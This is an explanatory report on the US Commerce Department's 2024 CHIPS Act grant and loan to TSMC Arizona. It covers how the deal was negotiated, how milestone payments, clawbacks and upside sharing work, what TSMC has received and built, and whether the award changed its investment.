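# TSMC Arizona's CHIPS Act award: the $6.6 billion grant and the $5 billion loan

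## What did the Commerce Department award to TSMC Arizona, and how was the deal reached?

On November 15, 2024, the US Department of Commerce awarded TSMC Arizona up to $6.6 billion in direct funding and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provides federal money for building chip factories, or fabs, in the United States. TSMC Arizona is a subsidiary of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. According to the department's press release that day, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*, the money supports three new fabs in Phoenix, on which TSMC planned to spend more than $65 billion.

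Direct funding is in effect a grant. TSMC keeps it unless it breaks the terms of the award, but it must repay the loans. According to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, the grant is $6.565 billion, including $65 million for workforce training, and the loans come to $5 billion. Some official tables combine the grant and loans into a total of $11.565 billion. Both amounts are maximums, and Commerce pays out the grant in parts as TSMC completes agreed milestones.

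Even at its full size the grant would cover only about a tenth of the planned $65 billion.

### Why the government wanted TSMC's fabs

TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips, according to *TSMC Arizona*, the project's official page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the CHIPS program. Logic chips process information rather than store it, and leading-edge ones are made with the most advanced manufacturing methods in use. TSMC's customers include AMD, Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Its chips go into smartphones, the central processors of data-center servers, and the graphics processors that developers use for machine learning, so most of the hardware behind current AI depends on TSMC.

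The US share of global chip production capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022, according to industry figures cited by GAO. In 2022, the country made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale. Production had concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea, where a war, a trade dispute or a natural disaster could cut off supply worldwide.

Congress had authorized a subsidy program in a defense law for fiscal year 2021. The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022, funded it with $39 billion for factory incentives. Commerce could use up to $6 billion of that to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees.

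The same law created an investment tax credit, separate from the grant and the loan. It originally returned 25 percent of a company's qualified spending on chip factories. In 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for property that enters service after the end of that year. TSMC said in April 2024 that it planned to claim the credit. If all $65 billion of the project's spending qualified at the original rate, the credit would be worth about $16 billion, well over twice the grant. Some spending will not qualify, so the credit would be worth less than that at 25 percent, but probably still more than the grant.

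In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, the first director and first chief investment officer of the CHIPS Program Office, explained why the government offered grants as well as a tax credit. Schmidt described the tax credit as a baseline subsidy. Fisher said that a company claiming a tax credit builds whatever it was going to build, while an office that can give or withhold money can ask for another fab or a newer technology. The TSMC negotiation was largely about those two things.

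### How a company got an award

The CHIPS Program Office opened the competition on February 28, 2023, according to NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Launches Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2023). Companies filed a statement of interest, an optional pre-application, and then a full application. Officials judged the full application on six criteria, giving the most weight to economic and national security. The other five were commercial viability, financial strength, technical readiness, workforce plans, and broader impacts such as community investment.

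An applicant that passed this review could receive a preliminary memorandum of terms, a non-binding document stating the proposed size and form of the award. Commerce then carried out due diligence on the project while the two sides negotiated the detailed contract. Commerce warned in each case that the terms of the final, binding award might differ from the preliminary ones.

### From one fab to three

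TSMC's plans for Arizona predate the CHIPS Act. On May 15, 2020, the company proposed a single fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) per month (TSMC, 2020). The fab would cost about $12 billion from 2021 to 2029, start production in 2024, and use TSMC's 5-nanometer process. Names like this identify generations of manufacturing technology, called process nodes. A smaller number means a newer generation, but it isn't a measured size.

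TSMC was already counting on public money. It cited a "commitment to support" from the federal government and the state of Arizona, and called US policy "crucial to the success of this project." So the CHIPS Act did not bring TSMC to Phoenix, although the expectation of similar legislation may have helped.

On December 6, 2022, four months after the CHIPS Act became law, TSMC (2022) announced that it had started building a second fab next to the first. The 3-nanometer fab was due to start production in 2026, and the two fabs together would cost about $40 billion. TSMC also moved the first fab from 5-nanometer technology to N4, a somewhat newer process.

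TSMC then delayed both fabs, according to *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the policy research arm of Congress. In July 2023 TSMC postponed the first fab from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. In January 2024 it postponed the second by at least a year, giving uncertainty about CHIPS Act funding as one reason. TSMC was negotiating over that funding at the time, so it had some incentive to give this reason, whether or not it was the main one.

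The fullest account of the negotiation is Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, an interview with Schmidt, Fisher and their colleague Sara Myers that gives the government's side. Commerce made its first preliminary offers to chipmakers around Thanksgiving 2023 and bargained over them until April. Leading-edge chipmakers had together asked for about $70 billion, far more than the whole program had. To size an offer, the office estimated the return a company would need to build in the United States, and how much federal money the project would need to reach that return. TSMC could credibly say that it would build more fabs in Taiwan instead.

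Schmidt said the approach to companies with a fab already under construction was to "fund a little bit of Fab One" and use that money as leverage to win commitments to a second and third. But by GAO's figures, TSMC's first fab accounted for $2.9 billion of the final award, a quarter of the combined grant and loan money. TSMC had begun building that fab before the law existed.

The leverage seems to have worked, at least judging by the timing. On April 8, 2024, Commerce and TSMC Arizona signed the preliminary terms, and TSMC announced a third fab the same day, raising its planned investment from $40 billion to more than $65 billion. The two sides explained the expansion differently. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, later told Reuters that "we had to convince TSMC that they would want to expand" (The Korea Times, *US finalizes $6.6 billion chips award for TSMC...*, 2024). TSMC (2024)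 said it was building the third fab to meet strong customer demand, though its chairman also credited the CHIPS Act with providing the opportunity. Both sides had reasons to favor their own explanation, and the timing is consistent with either.

### From preliminary terms to a binding contract

It took another seven months to turn the preliminary terms into a contract. Schmidt and Fisher had expected lawyers to handle most of this stage, but the companies reacted badly to the office's draft award documents. They objected mainly to the clauses on who would bear the risk, which covered when the government could stop paying, when it could demand money back, and who could end the agreement. Federal programs usually leave such matters to the government's discretion. But the companies were committing billions of dollars under agreements that would run for ten years or more, and they wanted assurance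 that officials they had never met would honor them.

Schmidt's team spent a week at TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan working through the text, and TSMC's team then spent a week in Washington. At one point Schmidt asked TSMC's lead lawyer how the draft compared with the company's contract in Japan. The lawyer replied that there was no such contract: TSMC submitted evidence of its investment and Japan paid. (Schmidt suspected that this undersold the complexity of the Japanese system.)

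Partly funding fabs that were already under construction caused another problem. The Davis-Bacon Act, a 1931 law, requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay the local prevailing wage. A company that took money for one of these fabs had to check what each contractor had paid before the award, which could mean tracing some 20,000 workers who had already left the site.

According to Statecraft's interview, nobody on the team believed in June 2024 that they would complete all their deals. Fisher and Schmidt focused on TSMC because they thought other companies would settle faster once the most important one had signed.

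TSMC's award was the second to be finalized under the program and the first large one. Polar Semiconductor, a small Minnesota chipmaker, had finalized its award of up to $123 million on September 24. TSMC's followed on November 15, ten days after Donald Trump won the presidential election and about nine weeks before he took office. Trump had attacked the CHIPS Act in an October podcast interview, arguing that tariffs would have brought chip factories to the country without subsidies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Biden's Commerce Department rushes to finalize $6.6 billion in chip subsidies* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Republicans "probably will" try to repeal the law, then retreated from the remark.

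In a briefing reported in Axios' *Biden administration finalizes $6.6 billion TSMC award*, a senior official denied that the election determined the timing of the award. The official said Commerce signed when it did because it had finished its due diligence and construction had advanced. That may well be true of TSMC, whose terms had been under review since April, but it is hard to believe that the political calendar had no effect on the program as a whole. The Congressional Research Service lists 19 companies with final awards by January 2025, and the 17 that came after TSMC all received theirs between November 20 and January 17, three days before the inauguration.

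The final contract mattered because the preliminary terms were not binding, and a new administration could have declined to go further. According to Axios, the government could not undo the final award without cause, even if Congress repealed the CHIPS Act. In March 2025, Trump asked Congress to repeal the act and use the remaining money to reduce debt or for another purpose. Congress did not repeal it, and as of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced. Companies without a signed contract fared worse. Twelve of them still had only preliminary terms in public records in June 2026, though GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) lists final awards for two of the twelve, Bosch and Powerex, by mid-July. Signed awards could still be renegotiated. In August 2025, Intel agreed to give the government shares in return for its award.

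### What changed between April and November

The funding amounts barely changed between the two documents, but the plan for which chips each fab would make changed more. The April column below is based on TSMC's announcement and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC*. The November column is based on Commerce's award announcement and the NIST project page.

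| | Preliminary terms, April 8, 2024 | Final award, November 15, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Non-binding | Binding |
| Direct funding | Up to $6.6 billion | Up to $6.6 billion |
| Loans | Up to about $5 billion | Up to $5 billion |
| Workforce money | $50 million | $65 million |
| Planned investment | More than $65 billion | More than $65 billion |
| First fab | 4nm, first half of 2025 | 4nm and 5nm, first half of 2025 |
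| Second fab | 3nm and 2nm, 2028 | 3nm, 2028 |
| Third fab | 2nm or more advanced, by end of decade | 2nm and A16, by end of decade |

Commerce advertised A16 more than any other addition. A16 combines the transistors of TSMC's 2-nanometer process with backside power delivery, which brings electricity to the chip from the rear of the wafer and leaves more room on the front for signal wiring. TSMC designed it for high-performance computing. In April the company had promised "2nm or more advanced" technology for the third fab, depending on customer demand, so naming A16 made the plan more specific. The public wording leaves it a little unclear how firm the plan is. Commerce calls it a commitment in its headline, but according to the project page, TSMC Arizona "plans to manufacture" A16.

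The other change got much less attention. In April, 2-nanometer production was the headline news about the second fab. By November, when officials were presenting the award as a step up in technology, NIST listed only 3-nanometer technology there and put 2-nanometer production in the third fab. This moved the first 2-nanometer chips from a fab due to open in 2028 to one due by the end of the decade. Neither the award announcement nor the project page gives a reason.

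Several news reports missed this. The Reuters story in The Korea Times still reported that the second fab would make 2-nanometer chips, which was the April plan. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, cited NIST's fact sheet but reported that the second fab would make both 2-nanometer and A16 chips. The project page lists the three fabs separately and is the better source for the plan as of November 2024.

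## How do the grant and the loan work, and what must TSMC do to get and keep the money?

TSMC Arizona signed a Direct Funding Agreement for the grant, and a loan guarantee agreement and several related agreements for the loan, according to TSMC's *Form 20-F* (2025), the company's annual report to US securities regulators for 2024. TSMC, the parent company, also gave the Commerce Department an "irrevocable, absolute and unconditional guarantee" of whatever TSMC Arizona may owe the department.

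The guarantee lets Commerce collect from TSMC itself, which made a profit of about $35 billion in 2024, three times the grant and loan combined, rather than only from a subsidiary whose fabs are all on one site in Phoenix. Commerce looked for this kind of backing when it assessed applicants with parent companies, according to GAO. The guarantee covers any financial obligation to the department, so it presumably applies to grant money that Commerce demands back as well as to the loan. But TSMC describes it as a promise to pay, not to build, so if TSMC abandoned the third fab, the guarantee would help Commerce recover its money but wouldn't get the fab built.

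TSMC filed summaries of more than a dozen land leases with the same annual report, but not the award contracts. Outsiders therefore know some of the terms from short official descriptions and must infer others from the program's general rules.

### Who lends the $5 billion?

The name "loan guarantee agreement" is a little confusing because Commerce calls the $5 billion a loan. In an ordinary loan guarantee, a private bank lends the money and the government promises to repay it if the borrower defaults. The CHIPS program also offered these guarantees, though NIST told investors it didn't expect them to cover more than 80 percent of any private loan.

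TSMC's lender appears to be the Federal Financing Bank, a government corporation supervised by the Treasury Secretary. The bank borrows from the Treasury and lends to federal agencies and to private borrowers whose loans are federally guaranteed. The best evidence is OpenOMB's *CHIPS Direct Loan Financing Account*, a copy of a White House budget office file that lists $5 billion of borrowing from the bank, later raised to $5.5 billion. These figures match the program's first two loans, $5 billion for TSMC and $500 million for the South Korean memory chipmaker SK hynix. NIST also wrote in a handbook for applicants that the bank's staff would help process loans.

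So the Treasury supplies the cash, Commerce takes the loss if TSMC Arizona defaults, and the parent company's guarantee protects Commerce.

Commerce did not give the loan's interest rate or length in its award announcement, or say whether the fabs serve as collateral. NIST's general instructions for applicants give some idea of the rate and length. Under those instructions, a borrower would generally pay a rate between what the Treasury pays to borrow for a similar period and what a commercial lender would charge for a similar loan. The loan would generally run through the construction period and for up to 15 years after it. In a presentation to investors, NIST put the possible total at 20 to 25 years.

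The loan options in the same presentation were corporate finance, where the lender relies on the whole company to repay; project finance, where it relies on the project's income; and a hybrid of the two. The parent guarantee makes TSMC's loan look more like corporate finance, although Commerce has not described it that way.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, TSMC Arizona can draw the loan against money it has already invested in buildings and equipment. The department mentions milestones only for the grant. The company doesn't have to borrow at all. The Federal Financing Bank's *Monthly Activity Report 2025 August* (2025) shows that the balance for the CHIPS program was still zero at the end of July 2025.

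### How does TSMC collect the grant?

TSMC has to spend its own money first. A grant payment then goes through these steps:

1. TSMC Arizona pays for the work, such as putting up a building or installing equipment.
2. When it completes a milestone, it sends Commerce a report and a request for payment.
3. The CHIPS Program Office checks the proof that the milestone is complete.
4. Commerce pays the part of the grant attached to that milestone.

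GAO describes these payments as "in effect reimbursements." As of July 2025, it counted 161 milestones across the 40 projects then in the program. They covered construction, installing equipment and showing that it works, and reaching minimum production levels. The U.S. Department of Commerce lists construction, production and commercial milestones for TSMC, but doesn't say what a commercial milestone is or how much money depends on each milestone.

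Commerce can take a while to check requests for payment. By July 2025, companies in the program had made 35 requests. Commerce had verified 18 and was still reviewing the other 17.

The contracts also let Commerce adjust a payment if the company's costs differ from the plan. GAO compared 24 milestone payments with the amounts in the agreements and found that 18 matched. Five were lower, by $15.4 million on average, and one was $9 million higher. These differences are small next to awards of this size, so a company that completes a milestone can expect roughly the agreed amount.

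Workforce money works differently. Companies receive it for carrying out training and similar activities, not for progress on the building.

TSMC warned investors in a filing not to treat any of this money as certain. It said a government could delay a payment or be unable to make it, even after the company had met every condition. Companies usually list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that TSMC expected trouble.

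### What happens if TSMC misses a deadline?

Each project has three kinds of dates, which GAO defines as follows:

| Date | Applies to | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated completion date | A milestone | It can still collect the payment |
| Due date, or "longstop" date | A milestone | It loses the payment for that milestone |
| Clawback date | The whole project | Commerce may demand back money it has already paid |

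Suppose, as an invented example, that a milestone carried a $500 million payment, with an anticipated date in 2028 and a due date in 2030. If TSMC reached the milestone in 2029, it would get the $500 million a year later than planned. If it reached the milestone in 2031, it would lose the $500 million but keep its earlier payments, as long as it finished the whole fab before the clawback date.

Neither Commerce's announcement nor NIST's award page shows how the expected production dates for TSMC's fabs relate to the dates in the contract. If the second fab opened after 2028, the delay would not necessarily cost TSMC anything.

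The contracts seem to give companies a fair amount of leeway on deadlines. GAO found that, as of April 2026, nine unfinished milestones across the program had passed their anticipated dates, but none had reached its due date. This count excludes Intel, whose remaining milestones Commerce removed in 2025, and seven recently funded projects. Commerce can also agree to move the dates. One company, which GAO does not name, renegotiated all three kinds of dates for two projects and now expects to finish each one two years later than it first agreed. In return, it added a project that it could start operating sooner.

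Commerce also has discretion over whether to claw back money. If it wants the fab finished, it might well prefer to extend a deadline rather than demand money back. According to GAO's summary, Commerce's documents recognized that putting recovered money into other projects would take more time and expense. Paying only after each milestone therefore probably protects taxpayers better than clawbacks do, because if TSMC never builds part of a fab, Commerce won't have paid for that part.

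### How much of the money is for each fab?

GAO has published a combined grant and loan amount for each of the three fabs. In the table below, the combined amounts are GAO's, and the ranges are calculated from them.

| | Grant and loan combined | Possible grant | Possible loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 (first fab) | $2.9 billion | $1.3–2.9 billion | $0–1.6 billion |
| Project 2 (second fab) | $6.4 billion | $1.4–3.0 billion | $3.4–5.0 billion |
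| Project 3 (third fab) | $2.2 billion | $0.6–2.2 billion | $0–1.6 billion |
| Workforce | $65 million | $65 million | None |
| Total | $11.565 billion | $6.565 billion | $5.0 billion |

The ranges depend on a law that bars Commerce from giving more than $3 billion to a single project without extra consultation, certification and reporting. In its footnote on this rule, GAO doesn't specify whether loans count toward the $3 billion. But it reports that Commerce took those extra steps for just one project, and later amended that award to less than $3 billion. The award for TSMC's second project was still $6.4 billion in July 2025, so GAO's account makes sense only if the limit applies to grants and not loans.

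If that is right, the second fab's funding includes at most $3 billion in grants and at least $3.4 billion in loans. The whole loan is $5 billion, so at most $1.6 billion of it is for the first and third fabs together, and the second fab's grant must be at least $1.4 billion.

The second fab receives 55 percent of the combined grant and loan money, but Commerce may not have put most of its subsidy there. If the entire loan is for the second fab, that fab has the smallest grant of the three.

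The package is well within the program's guidelines. NIST expected grants to cover 5 to 15 percent of a project's capital spending, and grants and loans together to stay below 35 percent. TSMC's grant is about 10 percent of its capital spending, and the grant and loan together are about 18 percent.

### What else did TSMC agree to?

According to NIST, TSMC Arizona agreed that "the company" would not buy back stock for five years, with exceptions that NIST does not list. A company that buys back its own shares gives shareholders cash it could have invested. It is unclear whether the ban covers the parent company, TSMC. A ban that covered only TSMC Arizona would do very little, because TSMC already owns all of its shares.

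TSMC Arizona also committed to support the development of advanced packaging in the United States with its partners. Packaging is the stage after the fab, when a company cuts the finished wafer into chips, protects them and prepares them for use in products. Advanced packaging connects several chips closely together, which has become an important way to improve performance. Without advanced packaging in the United States, a customer might have to send a chip made in Phoenix abroad before using it.

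TSMC must "support the development" of packaging, but NIST does not publicly specify a plant, amount or date. In March 2025 TSMC announced plans to build two advanced packaging plants of its own in the United States, but these are part of its later expansion plans, not the three fabs in the award.

The workforce commitment has a definite budget, though the award page has no breakdown of how TSMC will spend it.

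### What does the program require of every recipient?

The national security guardrails apply to all recipients of CHIPS Act money. As TSMC summarizes them, they can restrict a recipient from expanding facilities in "foreign countries of concern." They can also restrict joint research and technology licensing with "foreign entities of concern" when the technology or product raises national security concerns. A company that breaks the conditions of its grant may lose future payments and have to return money already received.

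The guardrails constrain TSMC in practice because China is a country of concern and TSMC has two manufacturing subsidiaries there. TSMC China began commercial production in 2004 and TSMC Nanjing in 2018. US export controls restrict the supply of American equipment to advanced fabs in China whether or not TSMC takes CHIPS Act money. The guardrails go further in one respect, because they also affect TSMC's decisions about how much to expand there.

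The program also requires upside sharing, which means a company must pay the government part of a project's profits above an agreed threshold. Commerce's main aim was to get honest forecasts. It sized awards by what each project needed, so an applicant could get a larger grant by predicting low profits. With upside sharing, a company whose forecast is much too low may have to pay the government some of the difference later.

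The rule covers projects with more than $150 million in direct funding, with limited exceptions. Even the lowest possible grants in the table above are well over that amount, so all three of TSMC's fabs should have upside-sharing agreements unless Commerce made an exception. TSMC's own terms are not in GAO's reports, but GAO gives the range for the program as of July 2025:

- The first profit threshold ran from about $3 million to $29.2 billion, with a median of $7.7 billion. These figures cover 21 of the 27 projects with agreements, because Commerce had yet to set the others.
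- The government's share of the profits above the threshold ran from about 2 to 31 percent, with a median of 22 percent, based on 25 projects.

A project that earned $1 billion more than its threshold would owe the government about $220 million at the median share. Commerce does not generally expect to collect any upside-sharing payments, because it set the thresholds well above the profits companies projected.

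Recipients must also make commitments to their workers and the surrounding community, including paid training and education benefits. GAO reports that some award agreements require the company to take part in the Labor Department's Registered Apprenticeship Program, but it does not name the companies. These duties are in addition to the prevailing-wage rule that complicated the negotiations.

TSMC's terms may have changed since November 2024. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce amended its agreements with 14 companies. It changed the workforce terms for nine of them, including by dropping childcare requirements and letting companies move money more freely between activities. Commerce also removed upside sharing from two projects and revised it for a third. GAO does not say which companies received most of these changes.

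### How much is the loan worth to TSMC?

TSMC has to repay the loan, so the loan's subsidy is only what TSMC saves by borrowing from the government instead of private investors.

That amount depends on an interest rate that Commerce has not announced. As a rough example, suppose that TSMC Arizona borrows the full $5 billion at once and repays it after ten years, at a rate half a percentage point below the market's. The company would save $25 million a year, or $250 million in total. Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, so at a discount rate of 4.5 percent those savings are worth about $200 million today, or 4 percent of the loan.

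The half-point saving is an assumption, but a large saving seems unlikely because TSMC could already borrow cheaply. In July 2022 the group sold ten-year notes at 4.625 percent, with high credit ratings of Aa3 and AA-, according to TSMC. Even a saving of a full percentage point for 20 years would be worth about $650 million today by the same method.

On the ten-year example, the grant and loan together would be worth about $6.8 billion to TSMC, and not the "$11.6 billion" that comes from adding the two maximums. Strictly, the figure should be lower still, because TSMC receives the grant over several years too. (None of this includes the investment tax credit.)

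The loan may cost the government even less than it is worth to TSMC. The budget file on OpenOMB lists a $55 million payment "to receipt account" next to the original $5 billion of lending. In federal loan accounting, such a payment usually means officials expect the loan to earn money for the government. If so, they expected to gain about 1 percent of the amount lent, after allowing for the chance of default. The government can gain even if TSMC gets a good deal, because the Treasury borrows more cheaply than TSMC can and lends to it at a slightly higher rate than the Treasury pays. However, the official method doesn't count what a private lender would charge for taking on the risk, so it tends to make government loans look cheaper than they are.

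## What has been paid and built since, and how much of it is due to the award?

### How much of the grant has TSMC collected?

TSMC received its first payment within weeks of signing the contract. Wendell Huang, the company's chief financial officer, told CNBC in January 2025 that $1.5 billion, a little under a quarter of the grant, had arrived in the fourth quarter of 2024. Commerce could pay it so soon because TSMC had already finished most of the first fab.

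According to GAO, Commerce certified a leading-edge logic fab in Arizona as complete in June 2025. This was TSMC's first fab, and a month later it was still the only finished project in the program. Completing it should have entitled TSMC to the rest of that fab's grant money.

GAO gives a total for payments to Intel but not to TSMC, though two sets of figures show the most TSMC could have received.

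According to GAO's 2026 report, Commerce had paid all recipients a total of $13.1 billion by April 2026, including $7.865 billion to Intel. Nearly all of the remaining $5.2 billion or so went to eleven companies for completing 24 milestones. TSMC must therefore have received less than $5.2 billion, because the other companies were paid from the same sum.

The second comes from TSMC's accounts for 2025, which show that the group received NT$75.16 billion in government grants for property and equipment in 2024 and NT$76.26 billion in 2025, or about $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion at each year's average exchange rate. These amounts combine subsidies from the United States, Japan, Germany and China. If TSMC records all of Commerce's payments on this line, Commerce paid it at most $2.5 billion in 2025 and, including the $1.5 billion from 2024, at most about $4 billion by the end of 2025.

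TSMC had probably collected between $1.5 billion and $4 billion of its $6.6 billion grant by then. The top of that range is unlikely, since it would mean the other three governments paid TSMC nothing in 2025.

### Has TSMC borrowed any of the $5 billion?

There is no sign that TSMC had drawn on the $5 billion loan by the end of 2025. The Federal Financing Bank had lent nothing under the program as of July 2025, and TSMC's accounts suggest that it had still lent TSMC nothing by December. The group's long-term bank loans were all in New Taiwan dollars or yen and came to only about $1.3 billion. Its dollar debt consisted of bonds that it sold between 2020 and 2022. The accounts don't rule out borrowing in 2026.

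TSMC hardly needs the loan. It ended 2025 with about $88 billion in cash and put more of its own capital into the Arizona subsidiary in January and February 2026. The option to borrow still has some value, particularly if market interest rates rise, but TSMC may well never use a large part of the headline package.

### What has TSMC built?

All three fabs are on or ahead of the award's schedule. The table's last column draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), which cites TSMC's own status page, and on equipment dates from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

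| | Schedule in November 2024 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | Production in the first half of 2025 | High-volume N4 production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3nm production in 2028 | Building finished in 2025; equipment due to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026; 3nm production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2nm and A16 production by the end of the decade | Equipment due to start arriving in September 2027; production still planned by the end of the decade |

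The first fab was about to begin production when Commerce signed the award, so its early start is less impressive than it looks. It still met the 2024 date that TSMC set in 2020 and abandoned in 2023. The second fab is ahead of the award's schedule but about a year behind the plan that TSMC announced in 2022.

TSMC has not given a more exact date for the third fab. It expects the second fab to start volume production roughly a year after the first equipment arrives. If the third took about as long, it would start production in late 2028, well before the end of the decade. That estimate may be optimistic, since the third fab will use newer technology.

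TSMC Arizona earned a profit of NT$16.14 billion (about $520 million) in 2025, according to Taiwan News. That is a good result for the first fab's first full year of production, since many people had expected Arizona to struggle because of its higher costs and TSMC's trouble finding workers. TSMC's newer subsidiaries in Japan and Germany both lost money that year. Arizona's profit was still less than 1 percent of the group's, and part of it probably comes from grants and tax credits, which reduce what the fab cost TSMC.

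Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches, according to GeekRadar. Since one device can contain several chips, these may supply fewer than 100 million devices. The figure also doesn't show what share of Apple's supply comes from Phoenix. AMD has tested and approved server processors made there and plans to make its next generation on the site's 2-nanometer process, but it hasn't given a date.

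Packaging is further behind. TSMC began early construction work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026. Amkor, an American packaging company that agreed in October 2024 to work with TSMC, broke ground on a nearby plant a year later and expected to start production there in early 2028. When Nvidia showed the first Phoenix-made wafer of its Blackwell AI processors in October 2025, the chips had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Until the Arizona plants open, a war or blockade that cut off Taiwan would probably also interrupt the supply of the most advanced AI processors made in Phoenix. Simpler chips are less exposed because more companies can package them.

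### What did the Trump administration do with the award?

The Trump administration left the award in place but wanted more in return. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that some of the Biden administration's awards had seemed "overly generous" and that he was renegotiating them. His leading example was TSMC, which had raised its planned US investment from $65 billion to $165 billion while its grant stayed the same.

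TSMC's contract probably doesn't require the extra $100 billion investment. TSMC announced it in March 2025, but the company's award still covered only three projects that July. Commerce added nine projects to the program over the next year, none of them TSMC's, according to GAO's list. If TSMC canceled its later fabs, it would break a public promise to the president, but it probably wouldn't lose any of its CHIPS Act grant.

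Commerce may have changed other parts of the contract. It amended the awards of 14 companies, and TSMC could be one of them, but GAO names only Intel. In one of the larger changes, a company delayed two projects by two years in exchange for adding a third. That company can't be TSMC, because TSMC's second fab is running early.

In August 2025, while Commerce was negotiating its stake in Intel, Reuters reported that Lutnick was also looking at similar stakes in other grant recipients, including TSMC. A few days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had no plans to seek shares in companies that were increasing their US investment, and an official named TSMC as one of them. The Journal also reported that TSMC executives had discussed giving the subsidies back if the government asked to become a shareholder.

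TSMC was worth roughly $1 trillion at the time, so a stake equal in value to the whole grant would have been well under 1 percent of the company. The executives presumably worried less about the cost than about having the US government as a shareholder, which could have troubled customers and the government of Taiwan. Their reaction suggests that TSMC valued the grant but could do without it.

GAO reports that one company besides Intel amended its award to give Commerce a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later. GAO does not name the company because the agreement is confidential, but it is unlikely to be TSMC, given the administration's statement about TSMC.

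### How has TSMC's Arizona plan grown?

TSMC has added $200 billion to its plans since Commerce signed the award:

- **March 2025:** At the White House, chairman C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center. This brought the total to $165 billion.
- **January 2026:** The United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal in which Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in US chip, energy and AI production. Lutnick said this included the $100 billion that TSMC had pledged the previous March.
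- **July 2026:** Wei announced a further $100 billion for Arizona on July 16, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). The money would pay for at least four more fabs and more packaging, and it raised the total to $265 billion, according to James (2026), in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*.
- **December 2026:** TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, with Trump present.

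At the December ceremony, Wei said that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said that this brought the total to $365 billion. Stimson (2026) reported in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* that the total might be $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The company put its official total at $265 billion. When Reuters asked about the difference, a White House official repeated the $365 billion figure.

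TSMC's number is more reliable, since the money is TSMC's and the company has good reason not to overstate its plans to shareholders. Even so, the $265 billion is a plan with no public end date, and most of it is for buildings that don't exist yet. Of the fabs outside the award, the fourth was in site preparation in July 2026, according to Chen, and the fifth has no announced production date.

None of the $200 billion seems to come with a new CHIPS Act grant. TSMC received no additional award before July 15, 2026, when GAO's list ends. Commerce had about $3.8 billion left at that point, too little to fund the July expansion on the same terms as the 2024 award. A grant worth 10 percent of the July pledge, the same share as in 2024, would cost $10 billion.

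The expansion can still receive a large subsidy through the investment tax credit, which has no overall budget. If all of the extra $200 billion qualified at the current rate of 35 percent, the credit would be worth $70 billion, more than ten times the grant. The real amount will be lower because some spending won't qualify. A company must begin construction by the end of 2026 to claim the credit, a deadline that the 2022 law set and Congress kept when it raised the rate in 2025. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab less than four weeks before the deadline, possibly to meet it.

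### Did the award change what TSMC built?

The case for crediting the award is weakest for the first fab, which TSMC announced before the CHIPS Act became law and had nearly finished when the award became final. TSMC would almost certainly have completed that fab without the grant, so the money for it had very little direct effect.

TSMC also announced the second fab before it had an award, but after the law had passed, when it could expect the tax credit and had good reason to expect a grant. The award may have affected how quickly TSMC finished the fab, since in January 2024 the company blamed part of the delay on uncertainty about funding. However, TSMC later attributed its faster schedule in Arizona to customers' demand for AI chips.

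The third fab is the most likely to be a result of the award, since TSMC announced it on the day it signed the preliminary terms. Commerce officials say they were bargaining for it. The fab raised TSMC's planned investment by about $25 billion, to $65 billion. If the officials are right, the $6.6 billion in grants the government offered was 26 percent of the investment it gained, rather than 10 percent of the total. The tax credit would come on top of that.

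Commerce sized the grant to fill the gap left after the expected tax credit. If its estimates were right, TSMC would not have found the project worthwhile without the grant, but those estimates depended partly on TSMC's own forecasts.

The project probably needs the grant a good deal less than it did when TSMC and Commerce agreed on it in 2024, because demand for AI chips is much higher and the tax credit has increased. The credit was 25 percent when Commerce sized the award, and the second and third fabs should now get 35 percent because they will open after 2025. If $40 billion of their cost qualifies, the increase is worth $4 billion to TSMC, about 60 percent of the grant.

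Whether TSMC needed a subsidy depends on whether a fab in Arizona was a better investment than the same fab in Taiwan. TSMC's profit in 2025 was about $55 billion, equivalent to the entire grant roughly every six weeks, but a rich company can still choose the cheaper site. The Arizona profit of $520 million doesn't show that Arizona was the better investment either. Even if the first fab had cost only the $12 billion that TSMC planned in 2020, that profit would be a return of about 4 percent, and the fab almost certainly cost more.

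TSMC's later pledges are the best evidence against the award's importance. Within four months of signing, the company promised three more fabs without another grant. Trump credits tariffs for the investment, and he had been threatening them on imported chips for weeks before the March announcement. The 2026 trade deal explicitly links the two, letting Taiwanese companies import more chips free of those tariffs if they build capacity in the United States.

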